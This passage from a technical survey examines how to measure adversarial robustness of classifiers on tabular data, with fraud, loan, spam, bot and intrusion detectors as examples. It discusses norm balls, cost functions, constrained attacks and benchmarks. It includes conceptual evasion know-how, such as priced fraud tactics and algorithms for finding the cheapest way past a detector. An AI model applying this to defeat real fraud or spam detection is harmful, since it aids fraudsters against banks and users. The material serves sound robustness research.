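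Goodfellow defends norm balls as a research problem because it has clear rules and is hard to solve. Results for the same norm and budget are comparable, although rankings can change at another budget. If the budget is small enough to preserve labels, every failure is a real error that an attacker with more freedom could also exploit. Passing a norm-bounded test is little evidence of security, so these tests work best as a minimum requirement.

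Goodfellow expected a simple method to win the toy game of defending within an lp ball and also to work on inputs that are harder to test. By 2018, however, the best results came from training directly on the measure used for testing, and those defences weren't robust outside the ball.

Researchers still use norms for images in 2026. Scionis and colleagues used them in their rankings, and *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) deal with lp attacks.

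Even as a minimum requirement, the test depends on small numerical changes being harmless, which is true of pixels but not necessarily of other data. Goodfellow considers the l-infinity norm relevant mainly to recognising objects in images. For detecting malicious software, he would replace the ball with the set of code changes that keep the program working.

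## What goes wrong when an lp ball is drawn around tabular, count or categorical data?

An lp norm compares changes in different entries by numerical size alone. This is tolerable for images, because every entry is a colour value on the same scale and nearly any combination of values is still an image. As Kireev and colleagues point out, a table might have columns for salary, age and marital status. An evaluator has to represent all of these as numbers before drawing a ball, and that choice determines which records are inside it.

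### Categories

Switching a one-hot category changes two entries by 1 each, so the change has an l1 norm of 2, an l2 norm of √2 and an l-infinity norm of 1, whichever two categories are involved. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of email domains. Switching to gmail.com is the same size as switching to rr.com, but anyone can easily get a gmail.com address, while rr.com doesn't accept new users, so switching to it can be impossible.

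One-hot encoding also discards any order among the values. Kulynych and colleagues one-hot encoded the 20 brackets in their bot experiment, so moving up one bracket and moving up 19 both have an l1 size of 2. They restored the difference by using an adversarial cost that increases with every bracket crossed.

The l-infinity norm also has no budget that lets an attacker switch exactly one categorical feature in a record that has several. A budget below 1 allows no valid switch, and a budget of 1 allows the attacker to switch every categorical feature at once. The l1 and l2 norms do better because k switches have an l1 size of 2k and an l2 size of √(2k), so a budget can limit the number of switches.

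An l-infinity ball with a budget below 1 still contains plenty of points, but they are rows of numbers that describe no possible record. A classifier will score them anyway. The bot account from earlier, (0, 1, 0, 0), has a score of 3. With a budget of 0.9, an attack can add 0.9 to the reply count and to the entries for browser and mobile, which lower the score by 0.5, 1 and 2 per unit:

3 − 0.5 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.15

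This gets past the detector, but it has 0.9 of a reply and two posting methods, each with a value of 0.9. The only real account in the ball is the original, so the evaluator would record a successful attack even though the attacker has no possible move within the ball. The smallest real evasion, two replies and a switch to mobile, has an l-infinity size of 2. On real bot accounts, Kulynych and colleagues found that ignoring such rules could understate the minimal cost by a factor of up to 26.

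Attacks written for images do produce rows like this. Silva and colleagues ran one on network traffic data, and it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. Treating encoded categories as quantities is a mistake older than adversarial examples. In *Gower’s Similarity Coefficients with Automatic Weight Selection*, D’Orazio (2024) warns statisticians that it is common and gives meaningless distances.

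### Scale

Age is measured in years and income in dollars. To make such features comparable, evaluators often scale each one so that its smallest value in the data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. If ages run from 18 to 98 and incomes from $0 to $500,000, an l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows a change of 0.1 × 80 = 8 years in age and 0.1 × 500,000 = $50,000 in income. These changes count as equivalent because of the extreme values that happen to be in the data, not because of anything about lending or fraud.

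Changing the scale can therefore change whether the same model's decision counts as robust. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant who earns $40,000 but would accept them at $70,000. If incomes in the data span a range of $500,000, the difference is 30,000/500,000 = 0.06 of the range, so the decision isn't robust at a budget of 0.1. If the evaluator leaves out the few customers who earn more than $200,000, the difference becomes 30,000/200,000 = 0.15 of the range, and the decision is robust at the same budget.

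Scaling doesn't make numbers comparable with categories either. Going from the youngest age in the data to the oldest has an l1 size of 1, while switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has a size of 2. An l1 budget of 1.5 therefore allows an 80-year change in age but not a change of phone.

### Counts

Counts have the same problem of scale, and they also change only in whole steps. If a count has a range of R, one step is 1/R after scaling, so a budget of ε allows εR steps, rounded down. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can add 200 replies to an account if reply counts run from 0 to 2,000, but can't add a credit card to a customer record if the number of cards runs from 0 to 5, because 0.1 × 5 is half a card. At this budget, the attacker can't change any count with a range below 10. Raising ε to 0.2 lets the attacker add one card, but also 400 replies.

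All lp norms treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1,000 to 1,001. This may describe differences between accounts poorly, since an account's first reply shows that it replies at all, while its 1,001st shows very little. Replacing each count n with ln(1 + n) makes the first step about 0.69 and the 1,001st about 0.001. This may suit the classifier, but if the attacker buys replies from a ghost-writer at $2 each, both steps cost $2, so the logarithm makes distance a worse guide to what the attacker pays.

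### Direction and price

A norm gives a change and its reverse the same size, even where attackers can move in only one direction. In the dollar version of the bot experiment, attackers could increase four features but not decrease them, so only 1/2⁴ = 1/16 of a ball in those features lay in directions they could move. Kulynych and colleagues also studied software that alters the pattern of encrypted traffic to hide which website a person is visiting. It can add dummy packets, but it can't remove real ones without damaging the page.

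Some features can't change. In an experiment on home loans, Kireev and colleagues assumed that applicants could alter 28 of the 33 features. An ordinary lp ball allows changes to all 33.

Possible changes differ greatly in price. Kireev and colleagues estimated what a fraudster would pay to change three categorical features of a payment: about $0.10 to disguise the device with software, $0.20 for a new email address, which takes more time, and about $20 for another payment card from a darknet market.

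| Change to the payment record | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | $0.10 |
| Email domain | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | $0.20 |
| Card type | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | $20.00 |
| Device and email domain | 4 | 2 | 1 | $0.30 |
| All three | 6 | 2.4 | 1 | $20.30 |

The l1 and l2 norms rank the 30-cent change to the device and email domain as larger than the $20 change of card. The l-infinity norm gives all five changes the same size, because it ignores how many features an attacker alters. Decision-tree researchers often use l-infinity limits, or other separate limits for each feature, because these let them split a problem with many features into simple one-feature problems. Kireev and colleagues object that such limits can't represent the total cost of an attack.

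Even within one numeric feature, the price may not follow the distance. Their loan experiment includes a credit score from 0 to 1, which applicants can raise by paying someone with a perfect score to share their credit. In the model, each deal moves the applicant's score halfway to 1 and costs $10,000, so going from a score of s to a score of s' costs

$10,000 × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − s'))

Raising the credit score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large. Kireev and colleagues chose the $10,000 for illustration and don't consider the cost model fully realistic, since they can't know how credit agencies calculate their scores. But a price that depends on the starting value is plausible for many features.

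### Imperceptible changes

Kireev and colleagues argue that imperceptibility has no clear meaning in fraud detection, which weakens the defense that the ball is meant only to keep changes too small to notice, not to measure the attacker's costs. They ask whether raising a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and how large an increase must be to count as perceptible. There is no obvious answer, just as there was none for the switch from Android to iPhone.

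They also argue that the standard would be irrelevant even if somebody defined it. A fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and still gets it past the detector has made a very noticeable change and a much larger profit. An evaluation limited to small changes would leave out one of the attacks a bank has most reason to worry about.

Researchers who do use imperceptibility for tables have little evidence to guide them. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, measures it by l2 distance because that norm is well established. According to the paper, nobody has tested the measures proposed for tables against human judgement or compared them with one another. For images, Sharif, Sen, Laidlaw and their colleagues all collected human judgements.

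Nandy and Chauhan (2023), in *Non-Uniform Adversarial Perturbations for Discrete Tabular Datasets*, agree that distance between records is not well defined. They instead measure distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that a model learns for each category. Embeddings can place related categories closer together than one-hot encoding does, but an attacker can't necessarily switch between related categories more easily, since two similar email providers may differ in whether they accept new users.

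The strongest reason to still consider how noticeable a change is is that a fraud analyst may also look at the record. Kireev and colleagues account for this by subtracting the expected loss from being caught from the attacker's gain. If an analyst would stop a $200 payment 10% of the time, the fraudster's expected gain falls by $20. The risk of discovery then reduces what an attack is worth but doesn't limit how large a change the attacker may make.

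### Changes that alter the true label

For tabular data, Kireev and colleagues call it counterproductive to require that a changed record keep its original label. A payment is fraudulent because the person making it has no right to the money, and it is still fraudulent if they disguise their device. The label therefore doesn't limit ε, so the budget has to be based on what attackers can do and afford.

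This argument works only if the true label depends on something that the attacker's changes don't affect. It is weaker for the home loans, where the label is whether the applicant will repay. A fake diploma, which Kireev and colleagues price at $1,000, doesn't improve an applicant's ability to repay, but a better-paid job might. They price each extra $1 of income at $1, whether it is earned or forged.

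Research on strategic classification, which studies how people respond to a decision rule that affects them, does make this distinction. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses "gaming" for actions that change the decision but not the true label, and "improvement" for actions that change both. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to loan applicants, who can raise either their apparent or their true creditworthiness. A lender wants to refuse applicants who have raised only their apparent creditworthiness and to encourage true improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) argues that the usual assumption of a fixed label is often too restrictive.

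The same issue arises in work on recourse, which is advice to rejected people about what they could change to get a better decision. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) discusses a proposal that adversarial examples are distinguished by the classifier getting their true label wrong. By that criterion, an applicant who gets a better job, receives the loan and repays it hasn't evaded the classifier. A model that gave the same answer everywhere in the ball would be wrong here, because it would have to ignore up to $50,000 of real income.

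Replacing the norm with a cost function doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose two applicants with identical records earn $40,000 and both later report $70,000, one after forging a payslip and the other after taking a course and finding a better job. Their new records are also identical, so any distance or cost computed only from the old and new records gives both changes the same value.

The evaluator has to distinguish the actions behind the records. If a rejected loan applicant can get accepted by forging a payslip for $500 or by taking a $6,000 course that makes them able to repay, the minimal cost of evasion is $500. If the lender then starts checking incomes with the tax office and forgery becomes impossible, an evaluator who counts every accepted applicant as an evasion will report that the minimal cost has risen to $6,000. But an applicant who can repay after taking the course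 is a good customer, so if forgery was the only dishonest route, the minimal cost of evasion is now infinite.

Fraud detection depends on the same condition, although it is easier to overlook there. A fraud remains a fraud however much its record changes, provided that the feasible set excludes honest ways of producing the new record. For example, the $20 price for a new card assumes that the fraudster buys it on a darknet market. Someone who pays with their own card instead is making a legitimate payment.

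### Hamming and Gower distance

Some of the geometric failures can be fixed simply by applying Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two records differ, to the original features instead of the encoded row. Any switch of category then counts as 1, and so does any change in a number, so the result doesn't depend on scaling or encoding. Hamming distance is also a simple cost function that assigns a cost of 1 to each changed feature. But adding one reply counts the same as adding a thousand, and a new device counts the same as a new card.

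Silva and colleagues combine Hamming distance on the one-hot columns with Euclidean distance on the scaled numeric features. They give less weight to attacks beyond a threshold, which is twice the number of categorical features plus the sum of the numeric features' median sizes. A valid switch from one category to another changes two one-hot columns, so an attack can switch every category in the record without exceeding the threshold.

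Gower distance is a standard way to compare records with mixed features. It comes from Gower (1971), in *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, who was interested in problems such as classifying organisms. Each categorical feature contributes 0 if the two values match and 1 if they don't. Each numeric feature contributes the difference divided by the feature's range. The distance is the average over all m features:

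d(x, x') = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ)/m

Gower's distance removes the dependence on units and counts each change of category as 1 before averaging, but categorical features still tend to dominate. D'Orazio shows this with two features, age and smoking, in data where ages span 85 years. Two people aged 15 and 78 with the same smoking habit are at a distance of (63/85 + 0)/2 = 0.37. Two 24-year-olds, only one of whom smokes, are at a distance of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) also treats this as a known bias and adds that the number of categories can affect distances. Evaluators can correct for the bias by weighting the features differently, but Gower noted that it is difficult to choose the weights rationally.

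Another defect of Gower distance as a measure of attackers' costs is that it depends on the rest of the table, so it can change when those costs stay the same. If the largest reply count in the data rises from 2,000 to 20,000, the distance for writing six replies falls to a tenth of its previous value. If the evaluator doubles the number of features by adding columns that the attacker never changes, every distance halves.

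### Weighted norms

A weighted l1 norm multiplies each change by a weight before adding:

w₁|x'₁ − x₁| + w₂|x'₂ − x₂| + … + wₙ|x'ₙ − xₙ|

If the weights are prices per unit, the total is in dollars. For categories, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues start from a table of prices for changing each value to each other value, and a record's weights are the prices of changing its current value. The bot account that posts through automation software has weights (0, 3, 9) for automation, browser and mobile. Switching to a browser changes its one-hot entries by (−1, 1, 0), which costs 0 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 9 × 0 = $3. Four replies at a weight of $2 add $8, so the total is $11, which was shown earlier to be the minimum.

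Because the weights depend on the starting value, a switch and its reverse can have different costs, and an impossible switch can have an infinite cost. The measure is therefore a cost function rather than a true norm. For numerical features, Kireev and colleagues similarly use one rate for increases and another for decreases. For the credit score, they first replace s with log₂(1 − s), which gives every deal a length of 1 and therefore a constant cost.

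Different measures still give different results for the three ways of disguising the bot account. The Gower distances in the table below are based on an assumed reply-count range of 0 to 2,000.

| Evasion | Hamming, by feature | Gower | Weighted l1, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six replies | 1 | 0.0015 | 12 |
| Browser, four replies | 2 | 0.5010 | 11 |
| Mobile, two replies | 2 | 0.5005 | 13 |

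Only the weighted norm identifies the cheapest evasion, because the others don't use the attacker's prices. But even with correct prices, the ball still contains impossible records. Nine-tenths of a reply would cost $1.80 under these weights, but attackers can only buy whole replies.

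## Do norm-bounded attacks work once they respect the rules of the data?

An evaluator can remove the impossible records from a ball without pricing anything. The budget is still a distance, but an altered record counts only if it also obeys the rules of the data:

maximise ℓ(f(x'), y) subject to ‖x' − x‖p ≤ ε and x' obeying every rule

Norm-bounded attacks that must respect the rules of the data are the main alternative to a cost model for tables. They often work very well, but only if they take the rules into account while they search. Attacks that ignore the rules mostly produce records that a bank could reject before the classifier scored them.

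### The rules of a loan application

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduces a small language for writing such rules. It covers features that can't change, permitted ranges and types, and relations between features.

Suppose someone applies to borrow $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. They can ask for a different amount but can't edit their credit-bureau history, so an attack has to leave those features unchanged. A range rule says that their income can't be negative. Type rules require the number of accounts to be a whole number and the term to be one of the lender's options, with exactly one 1 in its encoded row.

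Relations are harder to satisfy. The applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts, and the monthly instalment I must follow from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

For this loan the instalment is $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000, it must also lower the instalment to $298.93. An ordinary lp attack changes the two numbers separately and will almost certainly break the equation that links them, because the valid combinations form a thin surface inside the ball.

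Other data have their own relations. In a table of web addresses, for example, the hostname can't be longer than the whole address.

### Penalties, repairs and evolutionary search

Simonetto and colleagues first tried ordinary projected gradient descent on a neural network that screens loans. The attack changed the decision on 22% of the rejected applications, but none of the altered records was valid. On network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), it changed every decision, again without producing a valid record. They then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid record near each altered one. Either the corrected record no longer changed the model's decision or the solver found no solution within the budget.

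An attack therefore has to account for the rules while it is changing the record. One way is to turn each rule into a penalty that is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For a rule that a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for a = b it is |a − b|. If the attack lowers the loan to $9,000 but keeps the old instalment, the penalty is 332.14 − 298.93 = 33.21, before any scaling. The attack then maximises the classifier's loss minus the sum of the penalties.

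An attack can also repair the record after each step, for example by overwriting the instalment with the value from the formula. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses both penalties and repairs in CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent). CAPGD also halves its step size when progress stalls, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point in the ball.

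These repairs don't always produce a valid record. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, summed the squared violations of six relations in attacked loan data. The sum was 158 for CAPGD's records. The paper's own repair method, which uses a neural network trained to remove noise, reduced it to 1.8 but not to zero.

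MOEVA, the second attack in the 2021 framework, uses evolutionary search instead of gradients. It starts with many copies of the original record, then repeatedly combines them and randomly alters the features that can change. It keeps the variants that do best on the classifier's score, the distance from the original and the total penalty. Because it needs only the classifier's scores, it also works on decision trees, which have no gradient. Against the loan network, it found valid evasions for 97% of the rejected applications, compared with 10% for the framework's gradient attack, a predecessor of CAPGD.

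CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. Against one phishing detector, MOEVA alone took 75 seconds and left 18.2% robust accuracy, while CAA took 17 seconds and left 8.9%. The combination did better because each attack succeeds on some records where the other fails.

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues also tested a graph search by Kulynych, Kireev and their colleagues, which looks for low-cost sequences of changes. CAPGD and MOEVA together succeeded on all but five of the records where the graph search succeeded. But Simonetto and colleagues counted evasions within a distance budget, so the comparison doesn't show which method finds lower-cost evasions.

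### What TabularBench found

*TabularBench* applies CAA to five public datasets, which cover loans, phishing URLs, botnet traffic, malware and survival in intensive care. Its extensive review found only these five with real data and known relations between features. The benchmark attacks only the most important class in each dataset, such as phishing URLs or rejected loans, and reports accuracy on that class.

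The table gives the results for ordinary training on four of the datasets, which Simonetto and colleagues had published with CAA. The columns on the right show five neural networks designed for tabular data. The budget is an l2 distance of 0.5.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 66.4–69.5% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 53.6% | 0.4% |
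| Phishing addresses | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 49.5% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
| Botnet traffic | 95.1–97.8% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 40.8% | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| Intensive-care survival | 72.3–79.8% | 45.9% | 60.9% | 50.3% | 63.8% | 5.3% |

Accuracy without an attack does not reliably predict accuracy under attack. The gap between the most and least accurate of the five loan models is about three percentage points without an attack, but more than 50 points under one.

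The high figures are less certain than the low ones, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no evasion exists. On the botnet data, RLN's robust accuracy fell from 94% to below 40% when the evolutionary search was extended from 100 to 200 generations, and to zero at 1,000. All five networks in *TabularBench* kept at least 93% accuracy on malicious software, but that dataset has 24,222 features and is hard to search. In the 2021 experiments, MOEVA found valid evasions for 39% of the malicious programs tested against a different type of model.

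A useless classifier can also have high robust accuracy, because the benchmark measures robust accuracy on only one class. One network, trained partly on synthetic botnet data, had 100% robust accuracy but 0.7% overall accuracy. It labelled nearly all traffic as botnet traffic, so no attack could get a botnet record labelled as benign. Reports of robust accuracy on one class should therefore include the false-alarm rate.

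The benchmark also compares CAA with attacks that ignore the rules. On the loan data, those attacks didn't lower the accuracy of any of the five ordinary networks. One phishing detector kept 90.1% accuracy against them but only 10.8% against CAA. Ignoring the rules makes these models look safer than they are, because *TabularBench* counts an invalid record as a failed attack. Kulynych and colleagues had found the opposite on bot accounts, where ignoring the rules made evasion look easier than it was, because they counted impossible records as evasions.

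Making an attack follow the data's rules doesn't fix how it measures distance. Simonetto and colleagues chose the l2 norm because they consider it suitable for both numeric and categorical features. But every change of category in a one-hot encoded feature has an l2 size of about 1.41, so a budget of 0.5 would exclude all such changes, even valid ones that are easy to make.

### Tabular foundation models

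Newer models for tables need no training on the task at hand. Their developers pretrain them on many synthetic tables, and the user then supplies labelled rows as context for classifying new ones. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on three of the benchmark's datasets with the same budget of 0.5. They also tested XGBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees. Each cell shows accuracy on the attacked class before and after CAA.

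| Model | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, were about as easy to evade as XGBoost and much easier than STG. An attacker may not need access to the foundation models. Evasions that Djilani and colleagues built against VIME on the loan data lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%.

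On the phishing data, raising the number of search generations from 50 to 200 more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models, while doubling the distance budget ε from 0.5 to 1 made little difference. A report that gives ε but not the search effort therefore omits part of what determined the result.

### When the evaluator applies the rules

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (August 2026) tested how much the result depends on when the rules are applied during evaluation. They attacked a small neural network on financial data, with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 on standardised features. They counted the altered records that both changed the decision and obeyed the rules, and averaged the counts over three runs.

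| Treatment of the rules | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the record after every step | 2,071 | 93.7 | 17 |
| Repair it, and freeze features the attacker can't control | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13 |

On the loan data, discarding invalid records only after the attack leaves about four evasions, but a better attack finds thousands. The first count is low because the attack did not search for valid records, so an evaluator who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

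For loans, the attack in the bottom row found more evasions than the one above it, although it controlled fewer features. Every evasion it found was also available to the less restricted attack, which must therefore have missed more than 700. About 22% of the less restricted attack's records were still invalid. The repair enforced the instalment formula but not every other relation, and freezing features probably kept the more restricted attack from breaking some of the others.

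For online payments, freezing features had the opposite effect and removed nearly all the evasions. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends on how much the features an attacker controls overlap with those the model relies on. They treat validity and the attacker's capabilities as separate questions, because a particular attacker may be unable to produce a record even if it is valid.

They also found that how they handled the rules can change which type of model looks best. On online payments, the neural network ranked first of three models when they ignored the rules, but XGBoost did when they discarded invalid records afterwards. They didn't rank the three models under an attack that enforced the rules as it searched, which is the ranking a bank would need.

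Their fourth dataset covers card payments, and its columns are anonymised. Nobody can write meaningful rules without knowing what the columns represent, so discarding invalid records changed nothing.

### AURORA's plausibility threshold

Silva and colleagues, whose tool AURORA appeared in November 2026, keep invalid and distant records in the evaluation but give them less weight. The threshold for their mixed distance, described earlier, is twice the number of categorical features plus the sum of the numeric features' median sizes. A record within the threshold has a weight of 1. Beyond it, the weight falls linearly to 0.1 at twice the threshold and then continues towards zero. Invalid categories add to the distance of a record already beyond the threshold.

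One experiment attacked a network intrusion detector with two categorical features, protocol and connection state, and two numeric ones. An attack designed for images changed 81.8% of the detector's decisions, but its records were about 147 away from the originals, and the weighting reduced the figure to 0.12%. A version of the same attack constrained to produce valid categories changed 42.9% of the decisions at a distance of about 4, and the weighting did not reduce that figure.

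The threshold in this test was about 4.03. The two categorical features contributed 4 and the medians only 0.03. Switching both categories gives a distance of exactly 4, and numeric features that run from 0 to 1 can add at most √2. The threshold therefore removes the absurd records but barely separates the valid ones, since even a record with every feature changed as far as possible is at a distance of 5.4 and keeps about 69% of its weight.

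A median is also an odd measure of how far a feature can plausibly move. If most customers have never missed a payment, the median number of missed payments is 0 and the feature adds nothing to the threshold. Adding the same constant to every value of a feature can change the threshold even though all distances stay the same. Someone still has to judge which changes are plausible, because statistics about ordinary traffic can't show whether an intruder can switch protocols and still carry out the intrusion.

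AURORA also combines its results into a score out of 100, where a higher score means a more robust model. Under attacks that produced valid categories, the detector scored 65 on average across the attacks and 13 in the worst case, compared with 83 and 73 under the unmodified attacks. Discounting bad attacks keeps false evasions from lowering the score, but it doesn't reveal real evasions. Silva and colleagues warn that a user could misread the higher scores from the unmodified attacks as evidence of robustness.

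### Validity, effort and evidence

The rules determine which records can exist, but not how much effort each one takes to produce. For example, they allow a fraudster to change either the device, for about 10 cents, or the payment card, for about $20.

In the loan example, the applicant could ask for $9,000 with the correct instalment, or claim an extra $5,000 of income. Both records may be valid, but the first means borrowing $1,000 less and the second may mean forging a payslip. An attack with a distance budget compares them by how the two columns are scaled. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe their budget as a stress test and recommend that future work use budgets based on money and attackers' costs.

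Rules still have a practical advantage over prices, because an evaluator can check many of them against data. A single genuine record that breaks a proposed rule refutes it. Prices usually can't be checked this way, since a table of payments doesn't show what a fraudster spent to make each payment look normal. *TabularBench* could take its rules from the definitions of the features, whereas pricing changes to those features would have required separate research into each kind of attacker.

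However, a rule can fit the data without being true. *TabularBench* sets the permitted ranges for loan features at the extremes of its training data, so an applicant who earns slightly more than anyone in that data would count as invalid. Rules that are too strict hide real evasions and make a model look more robust than it is. CaFA, an attack that Djilani and colleagues describe, carries the same risk because it finds its rules by searching the data for patterns, and some of those patterns may be coincidences that don't hold for new genuine records.

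The rule that a feature can't change is the hardest to check because it depends on what the attacker can do. A table shows borrowers' values, but not which ones a dishonest borrower could alter. Freezing a feature assumes the attacker can't change it at all, while leaving it free assumes only the shared distance budget limits the change. Either choice is a guess, and on the online payments data that guess changed the number of evasions from about 94 to 4.

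## How hard is the cheapest evasion to find?

Finding the cheapest evasion is hard in the worst case, even when the allowed changes and their costs are specified correctly. The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of features, so thirty binary features allow more than a billion records. This difficulty may not protect a classifier in practice, because an attacker rarely needs the exact minimum, and evasions that cost slightly more are often easy to find.

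### An attacker who knows the model

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studies a spammer who knows exactly how the filter works. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence and adds it all into a score. To get a message through, the spammer has to lower its score by some amount, the gap.

Let W(i, v) be the price of changing feature i to the value v, and let Δ(i, v) be the amount by which that change lowers the score. The variable δ(i, v) is 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 if not. The cheapest evasion is the solution of an integer program:

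minimise the sum of W(i, v) × δ(i, v)

subject to the sum of Δ(i, v) × δ(i, v) ≥ gap, with at most one new value for each feature

This program is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every case of it would also yield fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm. A fast algorithm here is one whose running time grows as a power of the problem's size, not exponentially. Dalvi and colleagues show this with the knapsack problem, which is to pack a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. The items here are changes the spammer could leave out, and the spammer wants to leave out the set with the highest total cost while still evading detection.

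The cheapest evasion is hard to find because changes come in whole units. Suppose a score has to fall by 10 points. One change lowers it by 9 points for $8, and another lowers it by 10 points for $10. An attacker who starts with the first because it gives more per dollar still needs the second and pays $18, although the second alone would have been enough for $10.

Dalvi and colleagues get around this with dynamic programming, which solves small versions of the problem and builds the full solution from them. They first round the score to whole units. Let best(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w units using only the first i features. Then

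best(i, w) = the minimum over v of W(i, v) + best(i − 1, w − Δ(i, v))

where leaving feature i alone costs nothing and lowers the score by nothing. If w is 0 or less, the cost is 0. If w is positive and no features are left, the cost is infinite.

The bot detector from earlier has the same form. Its score has to fall from 3 to 0, a gap of 6 units of half a point each. A reply costs $2 and closes 1 unit, a switch to a browser costs $3 and closes 2, and a switch to mobile costs $9 and closes 4. The program starts with the posting method, where closing 1 or 2 units costs $3, closing 3 or 4 costs $9, and closing more is impossible. It then adds the replies.

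| Replies | Units still to close | Cheapest posting change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6 or 5 | none is enough | infinite |
| 2 | 4 | mobile, $9 | $13 |
| 3 | 3 | mobile, $9 | $15 |
| 4 | 2 | browser, $3 | $11 |
| 5 | 1 | browser, $3 | $13 |
| 6 | 0 | none, $0 | $12 |

The minimum is again $11. The running time is proportional to the gap times the total number of feature values. Here the gap is 6 units and there are 10 feature values (three posting methods and seven reply counts, from 0 to 6), which gives 60 steps. If the weights were precise to a hundredth of a point, the gap would be 300 units and the work would be 50 times as great. Each extra decimal place multiplies the work by ten, so the problem is hard only when many decimal places matter. An attacker who accepts a small rounding error can avoid the difficulty.

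Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a mailing list archive containing 481 spam messages. The spammer could spend up to 20 units on each message because that was the assumed gain from getting it through.

| What the spammer can do | Price | Spam that got through, of 481 | Average search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 94 | – |
| Add words | 1 per word | 481 | under 5 ms |
| Add words | 0.1 per character | 477 | about 500 ms |
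| Replace words with synonyms | 1 per word | 408 | under 5 ms |

Although the problem is NP-hard, solving it took at most half a second per message on average on 2004 computers. Choosing which words to add is easier still when each counts as 1 unit, because the spammer can add the most helpful words first.

Finding the cheapest evasion can be hard even when every change costs the same. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers with yes-or-no features and asked whether k changes are enough to alter a decision. They proved that this can be answered in polynomial time for linear models and decision trees, but that it is NP-complete for neural networks with hidden layers, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed evasion is easy to check. For linear models, then, the difficulty comes from unequal costs.

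### An attacker who can only submit inputs

Spammers usually don't know a filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the decisions, for example by sending messages to a test account. Each submission is a query. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags, one that it accepts, and a cost function.

Finding c* exactly may take too many queries, so Lowd and Meek also defined a weaker goal, which is to find an accepted input x' that costs at most k times the minimum:

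c(x, x') ≤ k × c*

A family of classifiers counts as learnable within a factor k if some algorithm can always find an evasion whose cost is at most k times the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole classifier.

For some classifiers, no such algorithm works. Suppose a classifier accepts only two inputs, and the attacker knows the higher-cost one. With yes-or-no features, the attacker can find the lower-cost one only by a lucky guess or by trying exponentially many inputs. A spam filter that accepted only two possible emails would be useless, so this example is little evidence of how hard it is to evade filters that people would install.

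Lowd and Meek's main results are about linear classifiers, which flag an input if a weighted sum of its features is above a threshold. The attacker incurs the weighted l1 cost described earlier.

If the features are continuous, an optimal attack needs to change only one of them. Changing feature i by one unit lowers the score by at most the size of its weight, |wᵢ|, and costs aᵢ. The feature with the highest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ gives the largest drop per dollar, and the attacker can keep changing it until the gap closes. Money spent on any other feature would achieve at least as much if spent on this one. So

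c* = gap × the smallest aᵢ/|wᵢ|

In the bot detector, switching to a browser changes the score most per dollar, by a third of a point. If the encoded row were continuous, the owner could evade detection for $9 by raising the browser entry from 0 to 3. But that entry can only be 0 or 1, so the real minimum is $11.

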